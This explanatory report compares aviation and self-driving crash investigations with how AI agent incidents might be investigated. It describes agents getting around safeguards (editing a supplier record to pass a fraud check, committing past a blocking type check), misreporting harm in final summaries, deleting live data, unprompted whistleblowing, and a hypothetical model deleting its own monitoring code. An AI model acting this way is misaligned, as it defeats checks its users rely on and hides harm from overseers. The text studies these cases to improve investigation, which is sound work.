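The NTSB's *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic* (2025) bases its argument for closing the route mostly on the distances between flight paths. A helicopter flying at the permitted 200 feet along the river's eastern shore would pass about 75 feet below an aeroplane on a normal approach to the runway. The gap would shrink further if the aeroplane came in slightly low or the helicopter drifted away from the shore, and the route had no defined side boundary to prevent drifting. The investigators then counted how often aircraft had come close. Between October 2021 and December 2024, the airport handled 944,179 commercial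 arrivals and departures. In that period, an airliner and a helicopter were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically on 15,214 occasions. On 85 of those occasions, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

None of this depended on whether the helicopter's crew, the controller or a faulty instrument had caused the January collision, because the gap would have been dangerous in any case. The investigators also weighed the harm the closure might do. Police, the Coast Guard and the government's emergency planners used the route, and holding helicopters in the air would have added to controllers' workload, so the investigators' second recommendation was to provide an alternative route. Otherwise the closure would cause little disruption, because the runway handled only about 4% of arrivals, and the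 same strip in the other direction about 5% of departures.

The transportation secretary accepted the recommendations within hours, according to Capital News Service's *On NTSB recommendations, FAA closes helicopter route near DC airport* (2025). Three days later the FAA (2025) announced it was permanently closing that part of the route, which went further than the NTSB had asked.

The board voted on the cause on 27 January 2026, two days before the first anniversary of the collision. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) lists 74 findings and 50 recommendations. Staff had proposed 48 recommendations, as KION reported, so the members changed the draft before approving it. The full report, of nearly 400 pages, came out in February.

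The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists several failures in its probable cause. The first are the FAA's, which had placed the helicopter route close to the runway's approach path, had failed to review it regularly and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk. The next is the air traffic system's excessive reliance on pilots to see and avoid one another. The helicopter crew, who did not keep clear of the jet, and the overloaded controllers come after that. The last causal factor is the Army's failure to make sure its pilots understood how inaccurate their altimeters could be, which led the crew to fly above the route's maximum altitude.

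An explanation from the first week would probably have started with the crew, who twice confirm on the control tower's recording that they can see the jet and ask to keep clear of it themselves. The board did find the pilots' failure to avoid the aeroplane causal, but the investigators also concluded that the pilots had been looking at a different aircraft. Retraining every Army crew would not have moved the route. The March recommendation dealt with the most urgent danger, and the following year of analysis led to a longer list of fixes to controllers' training, altimeter manuals, collision warnings and the way the FAA reviews helicopter routes across the country.

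### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 a test car controlled by Uber's driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. The next day the city's police chief, Sylvia Moir, said that Uber was likely not at fault (Jenkins, 2018, *Police Say Uber Is Likely Not at Fault*). Phoenix New Times quotes her saying that Herzberg "came from the shadows right into the roadway" and that a human driver would also have struggled to avoid her. Moir described her view as preliminary, but it was still a judgement about fault, made within a day and largely from the car's video.

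The NTSB's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, which came out that May, offers no opinion on fault. It reports when the software detected Herzberg and that Uber had disabled emergency braking while the software was driving. It also includes the operator's statement that she had been watching the car's display and had used neither of her phones before the crash, and notes that investigators were still gathering data about the phones.

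The phone data contradicted her statement. Streaming service records showed that her account had been playing a television show from 9:16 p.m. until 9:59 p.m., a minute after the crash. The NTSB had nothing to retract, because it had attributed the statement to her without presenting it as fact.

Evidence also contradicted the police chief's claim about shadows. Four days after the crash, police restaged the scene at night while NTSB investigators watched. An officer in similar dark clothes stood near the spot with a bicycle while another officer drove the same car slowly towards her, and the driver could see her from 637 feet away. Investigators also found that nothing had blocked the operator's view in the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, and that the street lights gave enough light to see by. The test was imperfect, since the driver was going at 5 miles an hour and knew somebody would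 be there, but after it, the claim that nobody could have seen her was very hard to defend.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and it did not predict her path correctly. When it determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent, it could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits. Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. It left the response to the operator, who looked up about a second before impact.

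The car also had Volvo's emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with that system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. There is reason for some caution about the exact numbers, because Volvo was a party to the investigation with an obvious interest in the result, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The board itself concluded only that switching the system off without fully replacing it removed a layer of safety.

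Investigators then asked why so much had depended on one person's attention. Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two operators to one. It filmed the operators but rarely checked the footage, and its self-driving division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager. The operator had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. People who watch a machine that nearly always works tend to stop watching closely. The NTSB calls this automation complacency, and Uber had no effective measures against it.

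On 19 November 2019, twenty months after the crash, the board named the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software because her phone had distracted her. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which the board traced to an inadequate safety culture. The board also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

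The order in which these findings list causes is open to question. In the Tempe finding, the vehicle operator's failure is the probable cause and the organisation behind her only contributed. In the Washington finding, the board began with the organisation and put the helicopter crew further down. The facts differ, but in both accidents people did a job badly that others had made too hard. Choosing which failure to call "the" cause is partly a matter of convention, and a reader who stops at the first sentence of the Tempe finding could conclude that Uber only needed a better employee. Lebow and colleagues recommended a broader statement of causation in 2000, and the Washington finding is closer to that.

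Publishing in stages did not fully control how people read the evidence. The NTSB released its Tempe documents about two weeks before the board met to decide the cause, and WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) described them as the agency's "conclusions".

### Slow reports and ignored recommendations

Twenty months is a long time to wait for an official cause, but both cases show that some safety measures can come sooner. Before the board's vote, Uber put a second operator back in its cars, began monitoring operators' attention in real time and made Volvo's emergency braking available during automated driving. In the Washington case, however, only two recommendations came early and 50 came at the end. Any hazard that investigators could recognise only through the full analysis went without a recommendation for a year.

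A more serious problem is that the NTSB cannot make anyone follow its recommendations. The board listed the FAA's failure to carry out earlier NTSB recommendations as a contributing factor in the Washington collision. One concerned ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the positions of nearby aircraft. The board found that this equipment could have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision. Six months after the final report, Homendy (2026) said in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* that the country was "no closer today" to addressing many of the safety gaps. Congress had taken up many of the recommendations but had not passed a final bill.

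This weakness has a fair defence, because a board that wrote the rules for helicopter routes would have been investigating its own work after the collision. Because the NTSB only recommends, it could put the FAA first in its list of causes. The drawback is that someone else has to act, and the Washington case shows that a regulator can act faster on two narrow requests than on 50 broad ones.

### Would a standing board work for AI?

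The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a national algorithm safety board, an NTSB for software, in 2016. The intrusion into Hugging Face made the question more pressing, and several bodies have since tried to do the work of such a board. According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, Senator Josh Hawley told OpenAI that a Senate subcommittee planned to investigate its role, and sent it 16 questions. Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, wants the government to examine systemic failures to inform regulation. A congressional inquiry can compel testimony, but its members are politicians who face elections, and it has no standing staff of model researchers.

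METR, which examined some of the OpenAI agents' transcripts, has called for investigations closer to the aviation model. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full inquiry into an agent's misbehaviour could take weeks or months, and that narrower first investigations could give the public the basic facts sooner. In a full inquiry, investigators would need to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts and interview staff.

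The United States has tried a similar board for cybersecurity. A 2021 executive order led to the Cyber Safety Review Board, which began work in 2022 under the Department of Homeland Security, with part-time members from government and industry. One of its reviews covered a 2023 intrusion at Microsoft. The board could not demand evidence, so it depended on companies' cooperation. The department dismissed all the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies.

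| | Who creates it | How it gets evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Congress, by statute | Legal powers, including subpoenas, and the party system | Cannot enforce its recommendations |
| NASA mishap board | NASA, after each serious mishap | NASA's own staff and records | The agency investigates itself |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | The executive branch | Voluntary cooperation | The government could dismiss it at will, and did |
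| METR at AI companies | METR and each company, by agreement | Access that the company grants | The company can refuse or narrow the access |

A statute only partly protects a board from the Cyber Safety Review Board's fate. All five NTSB members signed the urgent recommendations of March 2025. The president dismissed one of them that May, and only three were at the meeting where the board decided the cause.

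METR's arrangements are the closest thing to a working alternative, and they have grown quickly. In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems for safety reviews (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). That access should let them look for records without asking the company for each one, which would make it easier to find the equivalent of Boeing's missing study. An outside team could also already be familiar with the systems when an incident happens. But Anthropic chose to grant this access, and no law requires its competitors to do the same. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), citing the New York Times, complained that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the outside audit. An evaluator that depends on a company for future access also has a reason to soften its criticism, even if its staff are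 honest.

An AI board could not simply copy the NTSB, partly because of the number of cases. The NTSB must investigate every civil aviation accident in the country, and it completes about three cases a year per employee by handling most of them in regional offices. An AI board could hardly investigate every incident, so it would have to be free to choose. It might take a few cases a year that are severe or reveal a new kind of failure, and treat a flaw that has appeared in a thousand places as one case. Companies would still investigate the rest themselves.

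AI models also change faster than aircraft. A report that takes 12 to 24 months may describe a model that its developer has already withdrawn. Uber had made numerous changes to its software before the NTSB published its final report on the Tempe crash, so the findings about the software's classification errors had lost much of their practical use. The findings about unsupervised operators and missing safety managers remained useful, and they would apply just as well to a company that leaves one tired employee to approve an agent's actions. A long AI investigation is therefore most worthwhile for organisational causes, while findings about a particular model need to come out within weeks, while people can still use them.

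An AI investigation board would also have to handle secret evidence, because training methods are valuable to competitors and details of an intrusion can help the next attacker. Aviation boards already do this. Companies mark their proprietary records when they hand them to the NTSB. Its investigators hear the whole cockpit recording, but the law forbids the agency to release the audio, so it publishes a written transcript instead. METR reviewed non-public evidence from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, but it could publish only the parts the companies approved. The companies had no editorial control, and the arrangement is a reasonable condition for voluntary access. Still, readers can't tell whether a company held back something that would have changed their minds. A board with legal powers could decide for itself what to publish.

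On balance, an AI board's most valuable feature would be its legal right to evidence. The board could be small and hire evaluators such as METR to do the technical work, but it would need the power to secure evidence immediately. Annex 13 requires the investigating country to protect the evidence and keep the aircraft in safe custody for as long as investigators need it. The AI equivalent would be an order, issued in the first days, to preserve the exact model version with its settings and transcripts before an update replaces it.

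## How do investigators get from events to causes?

Once investigators have secured the logs and the right model version, they have a record of events but still need to explain them. They can choose among many methods, and the choice affects which causes they find. Four common methods give noticeably different answers when applied to the same invented incident.

### A fraudulent invoice

A furniture maker uses an AI agent to read invoices from a mailbox and pay them through the company's payment software. One Tuesday a fraudster posing as the company's timber supplier emails an invoice for $48,000 with a new bank account number, and the agent pays it. The company finds out on Friday, when the real supplier phones to ask for its money.

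By that evening, staff have two explanations. The finance team blames the lack of a limit above which a person must approve a payment. The IT team blames the model. The payment software first rejected the payment because the account number did not match the supplier's record. The agent then changed the record and tried again, so IT thinks the model tends to work around checks. The company can set a limit in five minutes, but a tendency to work around checks could cause trouble in every other job the company gives the model.

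The table gives rough estimates of the effort each method would take for an incident of this size.

| Method | What it needs | Rough effort | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline with counterfactual tests | Logs, the transcript, bank records and a test copy of the system | A day for the timeline, several more for the tests | The order of events, and which conditions the loss depended on |
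| Five whys | A few people who know the work | An hour | One chain of causes |
| Fault tree | Knowledge of the payment process, and ideally error rates | One to three days | The combinations of conditions that can cause the loss |
| CAST | Interviews, procedures and records of changes | Two to six weeks | Why each level of control failed |

### A timeline with counterfactual tests

The investigator lists the events in order and notes which system recorded each one.

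| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Tue 09:02 | The invoice arrives from an address one letter different from the supplier's | Mail server |
| 09:14 | The agent submits the payment and the software rejects it | Payment log |
| 09:15 | The agent changes the account number in the supplier's record | Database log |
| 09:16 | The agent resubmits the payment and the software accepts it | Payment log |
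| 09:17 | The bank sends the money | Bank statement |
| Fri 11:30 | The real supplier phones | Staff notes |

The agent's closing summary is a poor source for such a table. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt reported agent incidents offline and ran current models through them. In 77 of the 136 sessions where agents built on Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm, the agent's final message omitted or denied the harm.

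A counterfactual test changes one condition and checks whether the outcome would still have occurred. If the agent had left the supplier's record alone, the software would have kept rejecting the payment. If payments over $10,000 had needed approval, somebody would at least have looked at this one. Both the edit and the missing limit therefore pass the test, although the investigator has only imagined the alternatives. But the missing limit doesn't appear in the timeline, because logs don't record limits that nobody set. An investigator who tests only the recorded events will find the agent's edit and may stop there.

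Wang and colleagues test an incident report's causal claim by experiment instead of imagining the outcome. They build two copies of the situation that differ only in the reported cause, then run agents several times in each because a model's choices vary from run to run. For the Replit deletion, the agent's software tests used the live database in one copy and a temporary database in the other. Current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions in the first copy and in none of the 15 sessions in the second. Across 108 such replications, five models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs when the reported cause was present, and in at most 1% when it was absent.

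The furniture maker could run its agent 20 times with a $10,000 limit and 20 times without. If the money leaves only in the runs without a limit, a limit would have prevented the loss. The investigator should also watch what the agent does in the runs with the limit. If it still changes the supplier's record, both explanations are right. If it splits the bill into five payments of $9,600, IT's explanation gains support and the limit looks like a weaker fix. Finding out whether the model behaves this way in other jobs would take experiments on the model itself.

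### Five whys

The five whys method comes from Toyota. A group starts with the problem, asks why it happened, asks why that happened, and continues for about five rounds. The two teams at the furniture maker might produce these chains:

| | Finance team | IT team |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the company lose the money? | Nobody looked at the payment | The agent changed the supplier's record |
| Why? | The company had set no approval limit | The software had rejected the payment |
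| Why did that lead to the loss? | The agent could pay any amount alone | The model puts finishing a job above respecting checks |
| Why? | Staff put off setting a limit until after a trial month | Its training rewarded finished jobs |
| Why? | Nobody is in charge of the agent's settings | The developer did not test for this |

In an hour, the finance team has found that nobody is responsible for the agent's settings, which the timeline could not show. The IT team's chain looks just as convincing, but its last three answers are guesses because nobody in the room knows how the developer trained the model. The method has no step for checking answers.

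A team using the five whys also follows only one chain of causes, which can leave out most of the others. *The problem with '5 whys'* (Card, 2016) gives the example of a hospital patient who received another patient's medicine. One reasonable chain ends with a badly designed label printer, and another ends with a culture of rushing the work. A full diagram of the incident contains more than 75 causes and contributing factors, and the five whys would identify only one or two of them. Card thinks any two teams would be unlikely to produce the same chain independently, and recommends that hospitals stop using the method for investigations.

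### A fault tree

A fault tree starts from the loss and works down to the conditions that could produce it. It joins conditions with an AND gate if all of them must hold and with an OR gate if one is enough.

- **The company pays a fraudulent invoice** (AND)
  - A false invoice reaches the agent
  - The account check lets it through (OR)
    - The agent changes the supplier's record
    - An employee changes the supplier's record
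  - No person stops the payment (OR)
    - Nobody has to approve it
    - The approver misses the fraud

The tree includes routes that the fraud did not take this time, such as an employee believing the email and updating the record by hand. Neither the timeline nor the five whys would have revealed these routes.

With estimates of how often each condition occurs, investigators can also use the tree to compare fixes. Suppose 100 false invoices arrive in a year. The agent changes the record for 30% of them, and an employee would independently do so for 10%. The chance that at least one of them changes the record is 1 − (0.7 × 0.9), or 37%. With no approval limit, the company pays 37 of the invoices. If a limit sends every such payment to an approver who misses one fraud in ten, the company pays about 4. If it instead stops the agent from changing records and sets no limit, it pays 10, so the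 limit looks like the better fix.

That result depends on the approver's mistakes being independent of the agent's. In practice, the approver would probably compare the invoice with the supplier's record, which the agent has just changed, and find that they match. If the approver misses six frauds in ten, the limit still lets through about 22 frauds, and stopping the agent from editing supplier records is the better fix. Real approvers may be worse than simulated ones. In Wang and colleagues' tests, none of the five models caused harm when a simulated user had to confirm their actions, but that user approved only what the task had asked for.

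A fault tree can contain only the causes that somebody thinks to include. According to Sidhu and colleagues, Mylius (2024) has used language models to suggest candidate causes for fault trees of AI incidents, which may help investigators miss fewer of them. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2026) argues more fundamentally that fault trees and similar tools are based on the assumption that accidents happen because components fail, whereas software often causes harm while doing exactly what its developers intended.

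Her example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands. An automatic device closed an outlet to keep liquid out of the exhaust gas system, as its designers intended, but this trapped the gas building up in the reactor. Nothing broke at the furniture maker either. The software accepted a payment whose account number matched the record, and the agent had permission to edit that record. A fault tree can include such events, as this one does, but an analyst who looks only for broken parts will leave them out.

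### CAST

Leveson's alternative is CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), which treats an accident as a failure to control a system. People and software at each level act on a model of the system's state, and they make mistakes when that model is wrong or when they lack the information to correct it.

In MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, the investigator first names the hazard and the safety rule that the system should have enforced. The investigator then works up from the physical events to whoever controlled them directly, and then to the managers and regulators above. For each person or organization, the investigator records their safety responsibilities, what they did wrong, what they mistakenly believed and the circumstances they worked in.

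The lecture notes apply this to Comair Flight 5191, whose crew took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006. Nothing on the aircraft had failed, but the runway was too short. Construction had changed the taxi route, and the crew's chart did not show the change. The airport had faxed a notice to Comair, but the airline left it out of the crew's papers because it relied on the airport's recorded broadcast to carry such notices, and the controllers had not included them all.

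The same analysis of the invoice might look like this:

| Who had control | Safety responsibility | What went wrong | Circumstances or mistaken belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Pay genuine bills to the right account | It changed a record after a rejection | Its instructions told it to keep supplier records up to date |
| The software's designers | Block payments to unknown accounts | They let one user change a record and then pay against it | They expected customers to give those jobs to different people |
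| The finance team | Supervise payments | They set no approval limit | They thought the account check would catch fraud |
| Managers | Decide what the agent may do | They gave it the access rights of the two clerks it replaced | They thought only the speed of the process had changed |

The last row comes from interviews. Until January, one clerk updated supplier records and another paid the bills. This division of work made fraud harder, but nobody had written it down as a safeguard, so nobody noticed when it ended. Leveson observes that accidents usually follow a change. At Moerdijk, the composition of a catalyst had changed since tests showed it was safe, and nobody had repeated the tests.

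Neither team had proposed this cause, and it leads to a better first fix than either of theirs. If the company removes the agent's permission to change bank details, the agent cannot repeat this workaround, whether or not the model tends to look for workarounds.

CAST can also miss causes. The lecture notes tell investigators to assume that people were doing reasonable things in their circumstances, which helps keep them from blaming clerks and pilots. But if the agent did understand that it was defeating a fraud check, an investigator who starts from this assumption may accept the instruction about keeping records up to date as a full explanation and never test the model. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) leaves open whether the theory behind CAST works for AI systems, and warns that an analysis is valid only within the boundaries it sets. In the invoice case, an analysis limited to the company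 would leave out the model's training.

The work also grows quickly. Analysts using STPA, a related method for finding hazards before an accident, consider each control action against four types of failure, according to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025). *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) points out that a company that has already done this analysis can save time later, because a CAST investigation can start from the same diagram. It is less certain whether the extra effort is worthwhile. Leveson, who has an interest in the answer, says that researchers have made very few scientific comparisons between STPA and HAZOP, the most common method in the chemical industry.

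### Sorting the causes of an agent's actions

The framework of Ezell and colleagues suggests what to look for inside an agent, which these four methods don't do because none was designed for language models. It covers the system and contextual factors described earlier and divides the agent's own errors into four kinds.

| Type of cause | In the invoice case | Records that would help test it |
|---|---|---|
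| System factors: training, system prompt, surrounding software | Training may have rewarded finishing jobs; the prompt told the agent to keep records up to date; the software had no approval step | Training documentation, change logs, the prompt, the software's code and logs |
| Contextual factors: task, tools, information | The agent had to clear all invoices by noon; it could edit bank details; the invoice was false | The user's instructions, tool permissions, the email |
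| Error in observation | It missed the wrong letter in the sender's address | Complete inputs, chain of thought |
| Error in understanding | It took the rejection to mean that the record was out of date | Chain of thought |
| Error in decision-making | It changed the record instead of asking somebody | Chain of thought, list of available actions |
| Error in carrying out the action | None, since the edit and the payment both worked as planned | Tool logs |

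The table distinguishes two versions of the IT team's story. If the agent wrote in its chain of thought that the supplier had evidently changed banks, it probably misunderstood the rejection. If it wrote that editing the record would get the payment past the check, it understood the rejection and chose badly. Neither reading is certain, and Ezell and colleagues present their categories only as a source of hypotheses to test. They also stress that an "error in understanding" describes observable behaviour and does not imply a human-like mind.

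To test such hypotheses, they recommend that developers and deployers keep:

- the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of each component around it, with times, session identifiers and version numbers;
- documentation of the system and its training, with a change log for each new version;
- the settings needed to rerun the incident, such as the random seed and the temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary;
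- for each tool, what the agent did or tried to do, how it got access, what instructions it had, what came back, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after use.

The incident report itself can be limited to redacted logs, the exact model and system version, and a basic description of the tools. The full records may be deleted before investigators ask for them. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and, by agreement, kept none for some approved customers. If the timber supplier had waited six weeks to phone, the developer's copy of the transcript might have been gone.

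The agent framework has one large gap for a case like this. It covers the missing approval step, but not the managers who merged two clerks' jobs or the lack of anyone in charge of the settings. HFACS, an aviation scheme that Ezell and colleagues describe, has separate levels for supervision and the organisation. An investigator could use the agent framework for the first row of the CAST table and CAST for the rest.

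### The dispute over root causes

Many safety researchers think the term "root cause" does harm. The MIT lecture notes use the term "root cause seduction" for the illusion of control people get from believing that an accident has a root cause. Investigators usually settle on an operator's error or a technical fault, which is fixed, and then the same accident happens again. Kitchen Soap's *The Infinite Hows (or, the Dangers Of The Five Whys)* (2014) brought this criticism to software operations, drawing on the safety writers Leveson, Todd Conklin and Sidney Dekker.

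Wang and colleagues' experiments give the objection some support. They took 208 sessions in which an agent had caused harm and had the same model redo the first harmful step with one thing changed, such as a warning added or a request removed. In 118 sessions, at least one change cut the rate of harm by half or more. In 62 of those, two or more changes each did so, which would make it arbitrary to call any one factor the root cause.

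A real dispute resembles the invoice case. PC Gamer reported claims that an AI coding tool had caused an outage at Amazon's cloud business by deciding to delete and recreate an environment, while Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls. Both explanations could be true, since a tool can delete only what its access rights allow. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the incident as a cloud-operations task, but no model they tried repeated the deletion. They explain that reports of such incidents describe the harmful command but little of what led up to it.

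The usual reply is that a company cannot fix 75 things at once, so somebody has to rank them. Card, a firm critic of single root causes, argues that the deepest cause in a chain is not always the best one to fix. In the hospital case, a barcode reader that stops staff from giving medicine without identifying the patient would prevent more errors than a better label printer, although the printer lies deeper. He wants hospitals to identify all the key hazards, then either address each one or deliberately accept it.

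By that standard, the furniture maker should first remove the agent's right to edit bank details, which it can do the same day. Next, staff should phone suppliers on a known number before changing an account, which also blocks fraud that works by deceiving an employee. Putting somebody in charge of the agent's settings will take longer and might not have stopped this fraud. Leveson might rank it higher, because she holds that fixing systemic causes improves safety most across an organisation. The two rankings are compatible if the company makes the quick repairs now and keeps investigating.

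So the critics are right to object to "the root cause", but investigators can still look for several root causes, and reporting forms should allow for more than one. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's draft form calls for "the likely cause" at first and leaves definitive root causes to the final report. Under the OECD's framework, reports indicate from the start whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor.

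### Do analysts agree on causes?

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured whether people or models assign the same cause to the same AI failure, mostly to check a dataset. They usually report Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Raters usually agree when the categories are broad. For *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted 156 incidents in services that run AI models into four types, such as infrastructure failures and operational failures. When the researchers had 31 of them labelled again, kappa was 0.89. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports that two raters agreed on all 20 incidents they both labelled, though the sample is small and the paper discloses a connection between the raters. For two incidents involving invented legal advice or citations, both raters chose the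 category that fitted the legal consequences rather than the mechanism, so their agreement on those two was not about the cause.

Reviewers disagree more when they have to locate a failure more precisely. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three experienced developers separately read the full records of tasks that teams of agents had failed. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.72 on which agent was mainly responsible and 0.64 on the step at which the failure began. The work is also slow. The three annotators in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) each spent between 23 and 31 hours on a similar set of records, and still disagreed about some of the uncertain cases until they discussed them.

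Language models do about as well on broad labels. Wang and colleagues asked a model to label 72 real incidents without seeing the existing labels, which had mostly come from other models. It chose the same root cause for 55 of them, or about three in four (kappa 0.70). *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compares a person's labels for types of failure with a language model's and reports a kappa of 0.72 for cases from research papers and 0.81 for cases from GitHub.

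Finding the exact step is much harder. In *DoVer* (2025), GPT-5 picked the human-annotated step only about 20% of the time. The researchers also checked whether the human label looked correct and whether other steps could be justified, so some apparent errors may be reasonable alternatives.

None of these studies gave two teams the logs, staff and time of a real investigation and compared their findings. Agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because two models can make the same mistake and a labelling rule can produce agreement by itself. Under Wang and colleagues' rules, labellers choose the cause closest to the agent's decision and use "unchecked authority", the category that covers missing limits, only when nothing else fits. The furniture maker's agent acted on a false email, so labellers would probably put the case under "untrusted instruction". Two analysts could agree on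 that label without settling whether the finance team or the IT team was right.

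## How can investigators tell why a model acted as it did?

The furniture maker still does not know whether its agent misread the rejected payment, which would be a mistake, or deliberately got around a fraud check, which would be misalignment. The logged edit to the supplier's record and the $48,000 loss are consistent with both explanations.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a 2026 essay on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, distinguishes mistakes from misaligned actions by what the AI system knew. A harmful action is a mistake if the system didn't realise it was causing harm, and misaligned if it knew it was violating the user's intent. Some researchers already grade tests this way. In an experiment in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a model can submit an override code that prevents a person's rescue. A grading model then reads the transcript and counts the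 action as harmful only if the first model understood what the code would do. The grader's instructions describe the death as "tragic but not murderous" if the first model thought the code would confirm the rescue.

The essay illustrates why this matters with a model that deletes the code its developer uses to monitor it. If the model was confused, perhaps because it was trying to make the software faster, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. If it meant to escape monitoring, it will look for a way around the filter, and the developer will need stronger and more expensive defences. These don't have to include withdrawing the model. The developer might instead accept closer monitoring that makes the model less useful, or give its safety team more staff and computing power.

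Once the furniture maker has removed the agent's right to edit bank details, what else it needs to do depends on why the agent acted as it did. If the agent made a mistake, a clearer error message and better instructions may be enough. A misaligned agent might persuade a clerk to change the record instead, and the company would have to check every other job it had given the model. Other companies renting the model would also want to know about the misalignment.

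### From reasoning text to experiments

Model forensics is the experimental study of why a model took a particular action. The research paper *Model Incrimination* describes a two-step method and tries it in six test environments where models behave in worrying ways. Investigators first read the chain of thought for possible explanations, then test those explanations by changing the model's instructions or surroundings and running it again. Nobody can look up the true reason for a model's action, so the researchers rely on agreement among several independent experiments.

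The essay recommends reading many runs by hand, not just the one that caused alarm. A chain of thought may be wrong about the cause and still suggest an explanation that nobody would otherwise have tested. For example, the furniture maker's investigators might notice that the agent repeatedly returns to its instruction to keep supplier records up to date.

Next, investigators work out how the explanations' predictions differ. Suppose they reword the payment software's error message from "account mismatch" to "possible fraud, phone the supplier". If the agent had misread the old message, it should now leave the record alone, but the new wording should make less difference if the agent was trying to complete the payment regardless.

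Investigators also have to run each version enough times. If an agent takes a shortcut in 13% of runs, a batch of 20 runs will contain no shortcuts about 6% of the time. With 50 runs, the chance drops to about one in a thousand. Repetition also helps to separate a consistent tendency from erratic behaviour. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides models' errors into a systematic part and an incoherent part. A single transcript is poor evidence of which kind of error an incident was.

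Aditya and Gerson used this approach to find out why Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, sometimes blew the whistle on a fictional employer. They asked it to improve an email seeking money from investors. The employer's files included a legal review showing that its main client used the product to monitor ethnic minorities in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, the model raised concerns in the email.

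The researchers first replaced the surveillance material with something mundane, and the rate fell to zero, which showed that the material was the trigger. Removing only the ethical content cut the rate to 35%, far more than any other single change did. The rate came close to zero, at about 3%, only when they removed several factors together. Some factors had an effect only after others were removed. For example, changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden did nothing on its own, but it lowered the rate once other factors were gone. An investigator who tested each factor separately would have wrongly ruled the country out.

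How often the model disclosed the surveillance also depended on the recipient. It did so in 88% of emails to the company's board but only 23% of those to a regulator and 11% of those to landlords. Aditya and Gerson infer that the model was responding partly to the recipient's financial stake in the company, because a purely ethical motive should have produced more even rates. Investigators could not have settled this from the model's own explanations, because the model gave many motives at once and the one it gave most often was not the one with the largest effect.

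### The blocked commit

The essay's most detailed case concerns another Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking. The researchers asked it to add an automatic check for type errors (places where code uses the wrong kind of data) to an existing software library, then add a marker file and commit it, meaning save it to the project's history. The library already contained a great many type errors, so the new check blocked the commit.

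The model could either fix all the errors before committing the file or violate its instructions by committing without fixing them. It chose a workaround in 13% of runs. Its chain of thought often included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work", and sometimes a claim that its own approach was more proper than the user's.

The researchers wanted to know whether the workaround was intentional and, if so, whether the model knew the developer would disapprove. They derived a prediction from each explanation.

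| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model avoids laborious work | It uses fewer workarounds as the number of type errors falls | The rate fell smoothly |
| The model mistakenly thinks it should leave the errors alone | When asked about the situation in the third person, it sometimes advises leaving them | It never did |
| The model knows the developer would disapprove | It tries to hide its workarounds from a review | The researchers found no sign of this |

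The last test let the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. Only a broad review would catch a workaround, so if the model was trying to hide workarounds, it should have picked a narrow review more often after using one than after an honest run.

The essay concludes that the laziness was real but finds no substantial evidence of misalignment. It is very cautious about the second conclusion. The model might have recognised the test and behaved well as a result. The choice of reviews might have confused the model, or the researchers might have designed the test badly. The model might also have known that it was breaking the rules but been unwilling to cover it up.

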